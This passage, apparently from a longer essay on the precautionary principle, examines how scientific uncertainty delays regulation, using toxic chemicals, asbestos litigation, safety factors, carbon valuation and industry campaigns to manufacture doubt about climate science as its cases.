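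Steel deliberately leaves the harm condition open, and according to Boyer he refuses to endorse "catastrophe" as the only right one. The philosopher Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification*, thinks this leaves a gap in the theory. Proportionality limits which precautions a version of the principle can justify, but the harm and knowledge conditions can be set in countless ways, some of which would make precaution far more expensive than others. In Munthe's view, only an ethical theory of risk can determine which settings are right, and Steel avoids supplying one.

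The criticism is more damaging to Steel's decision rules than to the meta-precautionary principle. If a legislature sets the threshold of harm too low in a rule that bans products, it will ban harmless ones, whereas the worst result in the meta-precautionary principle is that agencies need workable procedures for some minor threats too. Lawmakers can therefore set a low threshold for the principle. They could even drop the threshold, as the strong version of the precautionary principle does according to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing principle*, and agencies would then only need to be able to reach decisions about small harms as well as large ones.

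"Serious" should describe how bad the harm would be if it occurred. If a committee counted a threat as serious only after scientists had established how much harm it does, missing evidence would keep the principle from applying, and the committee could wait for years without violating it. Before anyone had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, officials could not have known how many workers would fall ill, but they knew that lung disease was serious. Some evidence that the harm may occur is still necessary, since one can imagine almost anything causing lung disease.

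### When does waiting count as inaction?

The hardest question about inaction is whether it includes doing more research, and the answer depends on the case. Manson lists further study, along with postponing and banning, among the precautions that a version of the principle can recommend. But under the five-step test for decision rules, waiting for more research counted as inaction.

The White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, advised US agencies in the version that applied until 2023 that if they lacked data, they could consider, as an explicit alternative, deferring a decision until further study supplied the data. It added that both delay and further analysis have costs. Sunstein thinks that agencies should in principle calculate the costs and benefits of delay, but that they usually can't because they lack the same information that led them to consider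 delay.

Part of the comparison can be made without probabilities. In the earlier example of a pesticide that has caused tumours in rats, the invented values were −20 if it stays on sale and causes cancer in people, and −4 for switching to the substitute. Suppose that both losses are spread evenly over ten years, that a free one-year study would settle whether the pesticide causes cancer in people, and that the agency would then act on the result.

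| | The pesticide causes cancer in people | The pesticide is harmless to people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it on sale, no study | −20 | 0 |
| Keep it on sale during the study | −5.6 | 0 |
| Switch during the study | −4 | −0.4 |
| Switch for good, no study | −4 | −4 |

Idle waiting, in the top row, is never better than waiting while researchers gather evidence, and is much worse if the pesticide is dangerous. A permanent switch is never better than a provisional one. An agency can rule out both without knowing how likely cancer is. The choice between the two middle rows depends on that probability, and keeping the pesticide on sale is better if the chance of cancer is below 20 per cent.

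Real studies cost money, run late and are sometimes inconclusive. If this one took five years, the outcome of keeping the pesticide on sale in the meantime could be −12 instead of −5.6, while the outcome of a provisional switch would still be −4 at worst. A study therefore counts as a response to the threat, rather than idle waiting, only if it can answer the question, has a reporting deadline, and leads to a decision even if the results are inconclusive. It also counts for less when the damage done in the meantime cannot be undone. The Rio Declaration forbids using uncertainty as a reason for "postponing" cost-effective measures, and a government that holds back an affordable measure until a study is finished is still postponing it.

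Monitoring is similar but depends more on the kind of harm. Checking a river every week for dead fish can protect the remaining fish, because the harm shows quickly and a polluting factory can stop discharging. But checking farm workers for a cancer that takes twenty years to appear mostly records harm already done.

A duty to disclose reduces the threat only as far as people can act on the information. A warning label lets a farmer choose the substitute, but it does little to protect a family living downwind. An agency that requires a label has acted, but whether it has done enough is a question of proportionality.

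Provisional limits are the clearest case of action under uncertainty, since they reduce exposure while the evidence is still incomplete. Ekman cites the European legal definition of the precautionary principle, under which officials may review a precautionary measure when more scientific information becomes available. A review date does not itself reduce exposure, but it can keep a provisional limit from becoming permanent by neglect and a period of study from continuing indefinitely.

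### Products that are not yet on sale

An agency that does nothing leaves products already in use on the market but keeps out new products that need approval first. Whether missing evidence leads to exposure or protection therefore depends on whether the legislature requires approval.

"Inaction" cannot simply mean leaving the law's default rule in place, as the usual treatment of vaccines shows. Boyer-Kassem (2016), in *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable*, observes that doctors use a vaccine only once studies have solidly established that it protects against the disease. If the threat is a side effect of the vaccine, withholding it is a precaution. But during an epidemic the disease is also a serious threat, and an agency whose rules forbid any use of the vaccine before the last trial ends is letting uncertainty block a response to it. The meta-precautionary principle counts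 against those rules, even though they look cautious.

It is better to define inaction by what happens to the people at risk. An agency is inactive towards a threat if it leaves them exposed when it could have reduced their exposure, whether by issuing a ban or by signing an approval. The same decision may therefore be action against one threat and inaction against another. The agency then has to weigh the two threats, using a rule that lets it decide even if the trial is unfinished or the epidemic is unpredictable.

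Manson worries that Steel's account tilts the process too far against new technologies. In his example of a genetically modified crop, scientists who follow Steel's advice may let concern for health and the environment influence how much evidence they require before they call the crop safe. Regulators then judge the scientists' report by a precautionary rule, which they use because their government has adopted a generally precautionary approach. The same possible harm thus counts two or three times. This is a real danger if each group adds its own margin of safety without knowing about the others. The groups could avoid it by agreeing at which stage to add the margin, and the meta-precautionary principle allows such an agreement because it doesn't set a margin.

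### The most defensible reading

Under these definitions, the principle forbids a government to use decision rules that would leave people indefinitely exposed to a harm solely because there is no well-tested predictive model, if there is some evidence for the harm and it would be serious. This rules out some procedures that a reasonable person might defend, such as waiting until economists have validated their estimates of climate damage. A government may still wait for a study that has an end and is followed by a decision, and may then do nothing if the remedy costs too much.

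Even under the principle, lawmakers have to judge how bad a harm must be to count as serious, and they will disagree. An agency may also repeatedly postpone its deadline, each time for a plausible scientific reason, so its compliance has to be judged from all the postponements together.

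## How does uncertainty stall the regulation of toxic chemicals?

In 1979 the chemical industry's own tests showed that formaldehyde, an ingredient of glues and pressed wood, causes cancer in animals. Ashford's *The Legacy of the Precautionary Principle in US Law* reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did not settle its limit for American workers until 1992, and then chose the mildest restrictions it could, leaving a lifetime risk of more than one in a thousand. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drafted a new assessment in 2010, but scientists at the National Academies criticized it, and the EPA did not publish the final version until 2024. In December 2025 the EPA proposed a different way of calculating the risk, which would raise the exposure it considers safe.

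At most of these stages, somebody could give a scientific reason for taking longer. Critics call this pattern "paralysis by analysis", in which an agency repeatedly postpones a decision while scientists carry out further studies. Paralysis by uncertainty usually takes this form, because an agency seldom announces that its decision rule has produced no answer. But uncertainty isn't always the real cause of delay. Ashford blames part of the formaldehyde delay on the Reagan administration, which at first did not act on its predecessor's plan to regulate the chemical.

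### How a case gets stuck

The delay starts with the burden of proof. If a chemical may stay on sale until an agency restricts it, the agency must produce the evidence. The manufacturer only has to find fault with that evidence, and it earns money from every extra month of sales.

Evidence of harm is also hard to produce, because small studies often miss real effects. Suppose toxicologists give a chemical to 50 rats and keep another 50 as controls, none of which develops a tumour. By the usual statistical convention, they need tumours in at least five of the dosed rats before they report an effect. If the chemical gives cancer to one rat in twenty, they have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that many. The same risk in people would be a disaster. If three tumours were enough, they would catch the effect 46 per cent of the time, but they would also raise more false alarms about harmless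 chemicals. The philosopher Cranor (1997) explains in *The Normative Nature of Risk Assessment* that nobody can keep both missed effects and false alarms rare in a small study of a subtle effect. A larger study would make both rarer, but it takes more money and often more time.

A completed study often raises new questions. If rats get tumours, toxicologists can ask whether people break the chemical down in the same way. If exposed workers get tumours, they can ask whether the workers smoked. Cranor cites the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's remark that one can always appeal to some unmeasured factor to explain away a link found in an observational study, so an agency that waited until this was impossible would never act. Harris, in *Environmental Policy Making*, adds that when uncertainty is very great, even a little new data can outweigh a regulator's earlier beliefs about costs and benefits.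 Officials can then justify waiting for yet another study.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how research can delay regulation for decades even when everyone acts in good faith and proposes only one more study at a time. In the model, each round of research takes three years, and *q* is the chance that its results raise a question the agency must answer before it can act. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.5, the agency needs two rounds on average, or six years. If *q* is 0.9, it needs ten rounds on average, or thirty years.

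When a rule goes to court, its opponents need to win on only one point. If the rule rests on ten independent findings, and the agency has a 95 per cent chance of successfully defending each one, its chance of defending all ten is about 60 per cent. When the agency loses, the judges usually send the rule back for more work. Officials who expect this will add studies beforehand or decide not to start a rule.

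### The length of the queue

While one chemical goes through this process, thousands of others wait. Cranor cites a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, who found that the EPA had 72,000 substances in its inventory under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It had evaluated only 2 per cent of the 62,000 that were already in commerce when it began work under the act. If 2 per cent took 18 years, the rest would take another 882. Over the same 18 years, the inventory grew by about 550 substances a year, while the agency evaluated about 70 of the old ones a year.

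These figures overstate the danger, because manufacturers no longer make many of the listed chemicals and most of the others may be harmless in the amounts people encounter. Companies reported roughly 40,000 substances still in commerce when the EPA asked them. But the current law also requires much more thorough evaluations. The agency must have at least 20 under way at any time and has about three years to finish each, or about seven a year. At that minimum pace, evaluating 40,000 substances would take about 6,000 years.

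Even substances already known to cause cancer face a long wait for assessment. In the 1990s, California had identified more than 500 of them, and an ordinary assessment of a carcinogen's potency (how much cancer a given dose causes) took between half a person-year and five. Ten toxicologists would have needed 25 to 250 years to assess them all.

An agency that examines chemicals one at a time will never reach most of them, however good its work on each. A legislator who read only its finished assessments would see careful decisions and no sign of paralysis.

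### Courts raise the standard of proof

In the 1970s American judges often let agencies act on incomplete evidence. When trade unions challenged OSHA's new limit on asbestos dust as too weak, an appeals court said that some of the questions lay "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge", and that the choice between too much protection and too little was ultimately a policy judgment. Another court upheld a very strict limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. Ashford reads that ruling as making precaution a duty, because the judges said the Secretary of Labor must act even where research is deficient.

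*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) is the best-known decision of this kind. The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol under a law that let it control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl, which made the additive, argued that the agency had to prove actual harm. That was hard to prove because people also took in lead from food, water and paint, and no study could neatly separate the sources. The court in Washington held, by five votes to four, that to endanger means to create a risk, and that the agency could infer a risk from evidence that was suggestive but not conclusive. The judges reasoned that if the agency had to wait for certainty, it could usually react to harm but not prevent it.

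The Supreme Court's 1980 benzene ruling required OSHA to show a "significant risk" before regulating. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The lead opinion didn't require scientific certainty, and it allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions. It considered a lifetime risk of one in a thousand clearly significant and one in a billion clearly insignificant. According to Ashford, OSHA under President Reagan then drew its line at one in a thousand, the least protective point in that range, and President Clinton left it there. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987 with a fuller risk estimate, so the ruling delayed that limit by seven years.

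OSHA also tried to set limits faster. In 1989, Cranor recounts, it proposed limits for 428 air contaminants at once, taken from an existing list by a professional body of industrial hygienists. In 1992 an appeals court overturned all of them because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. Most of OSHA's limits still date from about 1970.

Judges had ruled that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to first decide what level of a hazardous air pollutant was safe, without considering cost. In twenty years the agency regulated only seven such pollutants. In 1990 Congress listed 189 and told the agency to base its standard for each kind of factory on the average performance of the cleanest 12 per cent of existing plants. Engineers can measure that performance without knowing how many cancers a pollutant causes, so the lack of a cancer estimate no longer delayed the standard.

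### The overturned asbestos ban

In July 1989, ten years after announcing that it was considering a ban, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The law allowed it to restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", but required it to use the "least burdensome" adequate restriction and to support its decision with substantial evidence. Rothschild (2024) attributes part of the delay to the White House budget office, which interfered with the rule and fought the agency over cost-benefit analysis. Everyone accepted that asbestos caused cancer, so uncertainty about asbestos itself was no longer the main obstacle.

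In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. It faulted the agency for not working through the alternatives between a ban and no action, and for not properly evaluating the dangers of the products that would replace asbestos. Ashford objects that the law required the agency to consider only whether substitutes were available, not how toxic they were.

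The ruling greatly increased the analysis required. The law listed seven forms of restriction, from warning labels to a ban. For thirty kinds of product with two substitutes each, that could mean 420 comparisons, each of which an opponent could attack. The EPA didn't try again, mainly because studying the substitutes would have taken so much of its staff and money. Ashford reports that the agency came to regard the law as a "dead letter".

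The judges had a reasonable point about some products. The agency itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe would cost between $43 million and $76 million for each life saved. Confirming those estimates would not have made the ban cheaper, so under the five-step test for decision rules, cost caused the inaction on pipe. For brakes, the court relied partly on evidence that versions without asbestos might cause more road deaths, a risk the agency had not studied. Uncertainty caused the inaction there, but it concerned the effects of the ban rather than the danger of asbestos.

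Steel's consistency requirement rightly makes officials consider the side effects of a precaution. But the court counted suspicion of the substitutes against the asbestos ban while demanding detailed proof in the ban's favour. An agency could avoid this imbalance by applying the same standard of evidence to asbestos and its replacements.

### The 2016 reform and its results

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco wrote that the 1976 law was universally recognized as weak and ineffective, and quoted Cranor's phrase that it left Americans "legally poisoned". Congress amended it in 2016. The EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and considers cost only when choosing restrictions. It no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome, can order tests more easily, and has deadlines.

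The agency has missed its deadlines. In December 2019 it named 20 chemicals and had at most three and a half years to evaluate them. It finished the first evaluation in September 2024.

An agency may also narrow its evaluation of a chemical instead of delaying it. Jacewicz (2020) argues that the EPA had the cost of regulation in mind when it planned its evaluation of the solvent trichloroethylene and left out the ways that discarded solvent can leak into the environment. Narrowing an evaluation this way lets an agency finish on time, but the result covers only part of the danger. The EPA also narrowed its evaluation of asbestos, at first considering only continuing uses of chrysotile, the one type still imported, until a court ruled in 2019 that it could not ignore asbestos already in old buildings.

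In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, 35 years after its first attempt. Industry groups challenged the rule in the same New Orleans court. In June 2025 the agency told the judges it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan in July. The rule gave most factories until May 2026 to stop using asbestos gaskets, and some chlorine plants until 2036 to replace their asbestos filters. Also in July 2025, the EPA announced that it would close its research office, which housed the Integrated Risk Information System, the agency's other main source of toxicity estimates.

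### How much evidence is enough?

Laws and courts disagree about the standard of proof partly because evidence alone can't settle it. No finite body of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, and Richard Rudner gave the classic statement of it in 1953. Criminal courts already reason this way when they demand very strong proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Doctors screening for breast cancer also do so when they accept many false alarms because they can check them with a better test.

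Let *p* be the probability that a chemical is toxic, *A* the harm done by restricting it if it is harmless, and *B* the harm done by leaving it unrestricted if it is toxic. Restricting it does less expected harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, that is, if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, an agency should restrict the chemical when *p* is above 50 per cent. If failing to restrict a toxic chemical is ten times worse, it should do so when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An agency that refuses to act below 95 per cent behaves as if restricting a harmless chemical were 19 times worse than failing to restrict a toxic one, which its officials would probably not defend if asked.

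Many scientists reply that their job is to report the probability *p* and leave *A* and *B* to politicians. Douglas (2000) answers with the studies of dioxin and cancer, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about how many tumours they saw. Someone had to classify the borderline cases before anyone could estimate *p*, and each choice made one type of error more likely.

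MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment and thinks the argument depends on a poor picture of science, in which researchers accept or reject one hypothesis at a time. The objection has some force, since a pathologist can report a range, say between 9 and 16 tumours, and let the regulator choose. But the ranges compound, and after a dozen such choices the regulator may receive an estimate that runs from no risk to a very large one. If she then asks for a narrower range before she decides, regulation is delayed again.

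Another worry, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Harris and Holm, is that scientists who give more weight to signs of danger will end up with distorted beliefs. Steel tries to answer this by letting concern for health influence scientific methods only if it never overrides the pursuit of truth. A toxicologist could therefore choose a sensitive test because missing a carcinogen would be serious, but she could not discard a negative result for that reason. Cranor adds that the amount of evidence needed should depend on how it will be used. A warning label, for example, requires less evidence than a legal limit on exposure.

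### Dividing by a hundred

Since the 1950s, toxicologists have had a procedure for deciding without full knowledge. They find the highest dose that produces no observed harm in animals. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* describes how they then divide that dose by uncertainty factors to get a reference dose for people, which is unlikely to put them at appreciable risk. The traditional divisor is 100, made up of a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.

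Suppose rats show no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing that dose by 100 gives a daily human allowance of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult and 1 milligram for a 10-kilogram child. If drinking water may supply a fifth of the adult's allowance and she drinks two litres a day, the limit for water is 0.7 milligrams per litre. An official can work this out in a few minutes without knowing how the chemical acts in the human body.

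If toxicologists have only a short study, or saw harm at every dose they tested, they commonly divide the limit again by a factor of up to 10, which could lower the adult's allowance to 0.7 milligrams a day. Because missing evidence makes the limit stricter instead of leaving the chemical unrestricted, the manufacturer has a reason to pay for the missing study.

Setting a limit for people at a hundredth of the dose that animals tolerate can still fail. Thalidomide harms human embryos at doses far below a hundredth of those that rats tolerate, so a limit derived this way from rats would not have protected them. Officials use a different method for most carcinogens because they often assume that any dose carries some risk.

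### Fast assessments and slow ones

Estimating potency is the slow step in regulating carcinogens. *Improving the Regulation of Carcinogens by Expediting Cancer Potency Estimation* (Hoover, Zeise and colleagues, 1995) describes a faster method for California's Proposition 65, which calls for limits at a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. The method takes animal studies from an existing table, chooses among them by standard criteria, and applies default calculations. For example, if each milligram per kilogram of body weight per day adds 0.1 to lifetime cancer risk, a risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 7 micrograms a day for a 70-kilogram adult. The faster estimates agreed well with regulators' full assessments where those already existed.

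Cranor reports that California used expedited procedures to assess 200 substances in less than a year. Conventional assessments of the same substances would have cost between $7 million and $70 million. He puts the cost of one expedited procedure at about $4,000 and of another at about $40,000. Even if those costs are per substance, the cheaper procedure would cover all 200 for about $800,000.

Faster regulation brings mistakes, and Cranor proposes judging a procedure by its total social cost. This is the number of false negatives times the cost of each, plus the number of false positives times the cost of each, plus the cost of testing. Suppose a hundred carcinogens await limits. A slow method sets limits for four a year without mistakes. A fast method sets all hundred limits in the first year, but ten are too loose to protect anybody and ten are needlessly strict.

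| Over 25 years | Slow method | Fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical-years without protection | 1,250 | 295 |
| Chemical-years of needless strictness | 0 | 245 |

The slow method leaves each chemical uncontrolled for 12.5 years on average. The fast method is better unless a year of needless strictness does about four times as much harm as a year without protection, even without counting the savings on testing. This advantage depends on errors staying fairly rare. If the fast method set half of its limits too loose, it would leave 1,275 chemical-years without protection, slightly more than the slow method.

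Cranor (1995), in *The Social Benefits of Expedited Risk Assessments*, made the comparison with a fuller model. One scenario followed the agencies' usual assumptions, and the other assumed that animal data and potency estimates were extremely unreliable. Expedited assessment had the lower total cost in both, across a wide range of values assigned to the two kinds of mistake. He concluded that it is better to assess many known carcinogens less intensively than to study a few carefully while the rest wait.

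Speed is harder to justify when regulators are trying to find out which chemicals cause cancer. A full animal study takes five to seven years and costs about $2 million, whereas laboratory tests for damage to genes are quick and cheap but less accurate. Cranor's preliminary work suggested that the quick tests are justified if at least 7.5 per cent of chemicals are carcinogens. If 75 of 1,000 chemicals were carcinogens, a test that was wrong 20 per cent of the time for both carcinogens and harmless chemicals would identify 60 of the carcinogens and also flag 185 harmless chemicals, so about three warnings in four would be false. That might be acceptable if a warning led to further tests, but not if it led to a ban. *Practical Values and Uncertainty* also finds that these methods have important limits, so somebody still has to choose whether under-regulation or over-regulation is more acceptable.

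Philosophers disagree about whether an agency does worse science when it chooses a faster, less reliable method. Elliott and McKaughan (2013), in *Non-Epistemic Values and the Multiple Goals of Science*, argue that practical aims can justify using a scientifically inferior method. Steel disputes their premise in *Accepting an Epistemically Inferior Alternative?* (2022), arguing that a slow, reliable method is not always better than a quick, less reliable one, even if knowledge is the only aim. The potency assessments support his view. A toxicologist who assesses four of 100 chemicals in a year knows those four very well but has no potency estimate for the other 96. A colleague using the quick method has an estimate for all 100, and about 80 of those estimates are good. If the aim is to know many truths as well as to avoid errors, the colleague may be doing better science as well as doing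 more for public health.

### No data, no market

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, made companies responsible for producing the data. One of its articles is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its properties. The information required increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. By the last deadline for existing substances, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

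Under the rule, manufacturers no longer benefit from ignorance, because a missing file keeps the product off the market. The rule does less to speed up decisions after the files arrive. German authorities who checked registrations for the largest-volume chemicals found that about a third fell short of the requirements, yet the products stayed on sale. To restrict a registered substance, European officials generally still have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. In January 2023 five countries proposed restricting some 10,000 long-lasting fluorinated chemicals as a single group, to avoid assessing them one by one. The agency expected its scientific committees to finish evaluating the proposal in 2026.

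Requiring data before sale can also do harm, as the example of a vaccine in an epidemic showed. Even for an ordinary chemical, a $2 million cancer study would use up ten years of profit on a product that earns $200,000 a year. The company might withdraw the product even though it is harmless, which is one reason to require less data on chemicals made in small amounts. Cranor notes that some parties have wanted quick approval of new products but slow, science-heavy review of old ones. He considers this self-interested and would design both procedures to reduce the total harm from mistakes.

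### What the defaults cost

Critics also object that cautious defaults compound. Suppose an agency applies three factors of 10 where the true differences are usually threefold. It divides by 1,000 when 27 would usually be enough, so its limit is about 37 times stricter than the typical case needs. The agency does this deliberately to cover unusual cases, but a reader who mistakes the limit for a best estimate of the dangerous dose will be badly misled.

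Defaults may also misdirect spending. *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, argues that without explicit estimates of risk, governments spend far too much on trivial risks in thriving industries and ignore much larger ones in industries that cannot afford the controls. The Clean Air Act's standard set by the cleanest plants is open to this objection because it is based on what the best firms can do, not on how many people the pollution harms.

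Uncertainty factors have a similar weakness. Suppose two chemicals both do rats no harm at 100 milligrams per kilogram. The first has full data and a factor of 100, so its limit is 1 milligram per kilogram. The second has only a short study and a factor of 1,000, so its limit is 0.1. If people take in 0.8 of the first and 0.2 of the second, only the second exceeds its limit, although the animal evidence suggests exposure to the first is four times closer to the harmful range. An agency could reduce this distortion by using cautious limits to protect people in the meantime and best estimates to decide which chemical to study or control next.

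An article from the Cato Institute questions whether such small risks deserve the effort. It calculates that an added cancer risk of one in 10,000 raises the average non-smoker's lifetime risk by at most a tenth of one per cent. That can fairly reassure one person, but if ten million people are exposed, the same risk means 1,000 additional cancers. Whether preventing them is worthwhile depends on the cost of the restriction.

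Manufacturers can sometimes reduce that cost. If regulators replace default limits when better data become available, a company that believes its product is harmless can pay for a study to get the limit relaxed. A large firm with a profitable chemical will often do this, but a small one may stop production first, and nobody may ever learn that the chemical was safe.

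## How has uncertainty been used to delay action on climate change?

Regulators of toxic chemicals deal with thousands of substances and usually know too little about each one. With greenhouse gases, scientists have understood the basic mechanism for decades, but they still do not know how much damage the warming will do or how to value it. This uncertainty can delay action unintentionally, when an agency relies on a method that requires a figure nobody can supply. People who profit from delay may also emphasize the uncertainty to convince officials and voters that they have to wait.

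### A benefit with no price

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets American fuel-economy standards, chose new ones for light trucks by comparing costs with benefits. It counted the value of the fuel that drivers would save but gave no value to the reduction in carbon dioxide emissions, because it considered the available estimates too uncertain. This had the same effect as valuing the reduction at zero. A federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected this approach in 2007. The judges accepted that the estimates varied, but wrote that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero".

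Suppose a stricter limit adds $110 to the cost of a truck, saves its owner $100 in fuel and prevents one tonne of emissions. The agency should reject the limit if preventing that tonne is worth nothing, and adopt it if it is worth more than $10. The American working group published four values for the social cost of carbon in 2010, and only the lowest, $5, would justify rejecting the limit. Leaving the value blank therefore determined the result. If economists had confirmed the central value of $21, the agency would have chosen the stricter limit, so its method fails the five-step test for decision rules.

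Replacing a missing value with an estimate solves only part of the problem. The models behind these values leave out many harms that nobody has been able to estimate, which in effect counts each of them as zero. Some omitted effects may be beneficial, but in 2021 the working group thought its figures were probably too low. Because this kind of analysis still produces a result, nobody notices a delay, but the missing knowledge weakens the case for acting.

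The central values that US governments have published since 2010 differ enormously.

| Published | Social cost of one tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 |
| 2016 | $42 |
| 2017 to 2020 | About $1 to $7 |
| 2021 | $51 |
| 2023 | $190 |

The first value is for emissions in 2010 and the others are for emissions in or around 2020. Only the rise from $42 to $51 is due to inflation alone. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, while the others counted damage worldwide. The administrations also used different discount rates, which set how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $8 today at a rate of 5 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and $138 at 2 per cent. The EPA based its value of $190 on a rate of about 2 per cent and newer studies of damage.

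Much of the variation comes from choices about how much weight to give foreigners and future generations. Climate research cannot settle those choices, so a government that waited for the figures to converge might never act.

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group by an executive order that described the social cost of carbon as having "a poor basis in empirical science". The White House budget office later told agencies to put a price on these emissions only where a law clearly required one. This returned to the approach of 2006, when the value was left blank. In 2009 the British government had stopped trying to value the damage and begun to value a tonne of carbon dioxide at what it would cost to meet the country's emissions targets. Engineers and economists can estimate that cost from known technologies, so officials can finish their analysis without a tested model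 of climate damage, but Parliament still has to choose the target.

### Selling doubt

The tobacco industry showed how useful doubt about science can be to a company. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief medical spokesman, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Five years later, an executive at the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal proposal that "doubt is our product". He thought doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind, and a way to create controversy.

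The sentence is often quoted as a confession, and it does show a plan to sell doubt. But the executive also wrote that people in the business recognized a real controversy, and that creating one in public would give them a chance to present "the real facts". He may have believed the science was unsettled. A much larger collection of documents gave stronger evidence of deception, and in 2006 it led a federal judge to rule that the major cigarette companies had for decades defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking.

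Some fossil fuel companies and their allies made similar plans. In August 1988, two months after the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, an Exxon public affairs manager drafted a company position that included emphasizing "the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Exxon's scientists had been projecting the warming since the late 1970s. In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared those projections with later temperatures and found that 63 to 83 per cent were accurate.

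In 1995 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group for oil, coal and car companies, had a primer on climate science written for its members. The primer called the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential effect of human emissions on climate, "well established". It added that nobody could yet accurately predict the size, timing or effects of the change. The primer thus accepted that there was a plausible mechanism for harm, which is all that Steel's version of the precautionary principle for the carbon tax requires. The lack of a predictive model is what Steel means by scientific uncertainty. In public, the coalition stressed this uncertainty.

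After governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, a group that met at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a campaign against it. The planners wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens recognized uncertainties in climate science. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz warned Republican politicians that the scientific debate on climate change was closing against them and that voters' views would change if they came to think the science was settled. He told them, "you need to continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". In 2019 he told a group of senators that he had been wrong.

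These documents prove that some companies and advisers planned to emphasize uncertainty as a way to prevent regulation. Luntz's advice is the most telling, since he recommended stressing uncertainty even though he could see it shrinking. But the petroleum institute's plan was a proposal, and the draft alone does not show how much of it anyone carried out. Nor do the documents prove that doubt caused any particular delay. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy, and neither objection depended on doubts about the science.

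The five-step test takes no account of motives. A rule that prevents action whenever the evidence is incomplete will do so whether a careful scientist or a lobbyist points out the gap. This is a practical argument for Steel's principle, because companies have less reason to pay for doubt when officials use a rule that works with incomplete evidence. However, an industry could still pay for alarming studies of a precaution's costs and side effects, which Steel's proportionality requires officials to consider.

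### When may an agency say it does not know?

In 1999 a group of environmental and renewable energy organizations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health or welfare. The EPA denied the petition in 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency claimed that greenhouse gases were not air pollutants under the act. It also said that even if they were, it would decline to regulate them on policy grounds, one of which was that the science was still evolving.

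In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) ruled 5–4 against the agency, holding that greenhouse gases are air pollutants. The EPA could avoid further action only if it found that they do not contribute to climate change or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do. The EPA had argued that voluntary programmes were already working, that regulation might weaken the President's position in negotiations with developing countries, and that starting with cars was inefficient. The majority called this a "laundry list" of reasons unrelated to whether greenhouse gases cause climate change.

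The majority also held that if the uncertainty was so profound that the EPA could not make a reasoned judgment about whether greenhouse gases contribute to global warming, the agency had to say so. The EPA's preference for not regulating "because of some residual uncertainty" was irrelevant, because the question was whether it had enough information to make a finding.

Dissenting in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Scalia (2007) objected that the majority accepted only profound uncertainty as a reason for the agency to put off its judgment, excluding other reasons he considered perfectly valid. The rule he describes is almost the reverse of Steel's, which lets a government hold back because a remedy costs too much, but not because the science is unsettled.

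The conflict mostly disappears once the decision is divided into stages. The Court was ruling on the first stage, in which the EPA decides whether there is a danger. Cost and foreign policy are not evidence on that question. The act requires the EPA to consider cost later, when it designs the standards, and to allow time for the technology.

The Court's exception for profound uncertainty differs from Steel's principle, but how much depends on what a "reasoned judgment" requires. Suppose scientists have a plausible mechanism for a catastrophe but no tested model of it. If a reasoned judgment requires the model, the exception lets the agency do nothing about a serious threat because of uncertainty, which Steel's principle forbids. If the mechanism and partial evidence are enough, the exception covers only cases with almost no evidence either way, and Steel's principle would not apply to most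 of those anyway. The Court did not choose between these readings, because the EPA had never claimed that its uncertainty was so severe.

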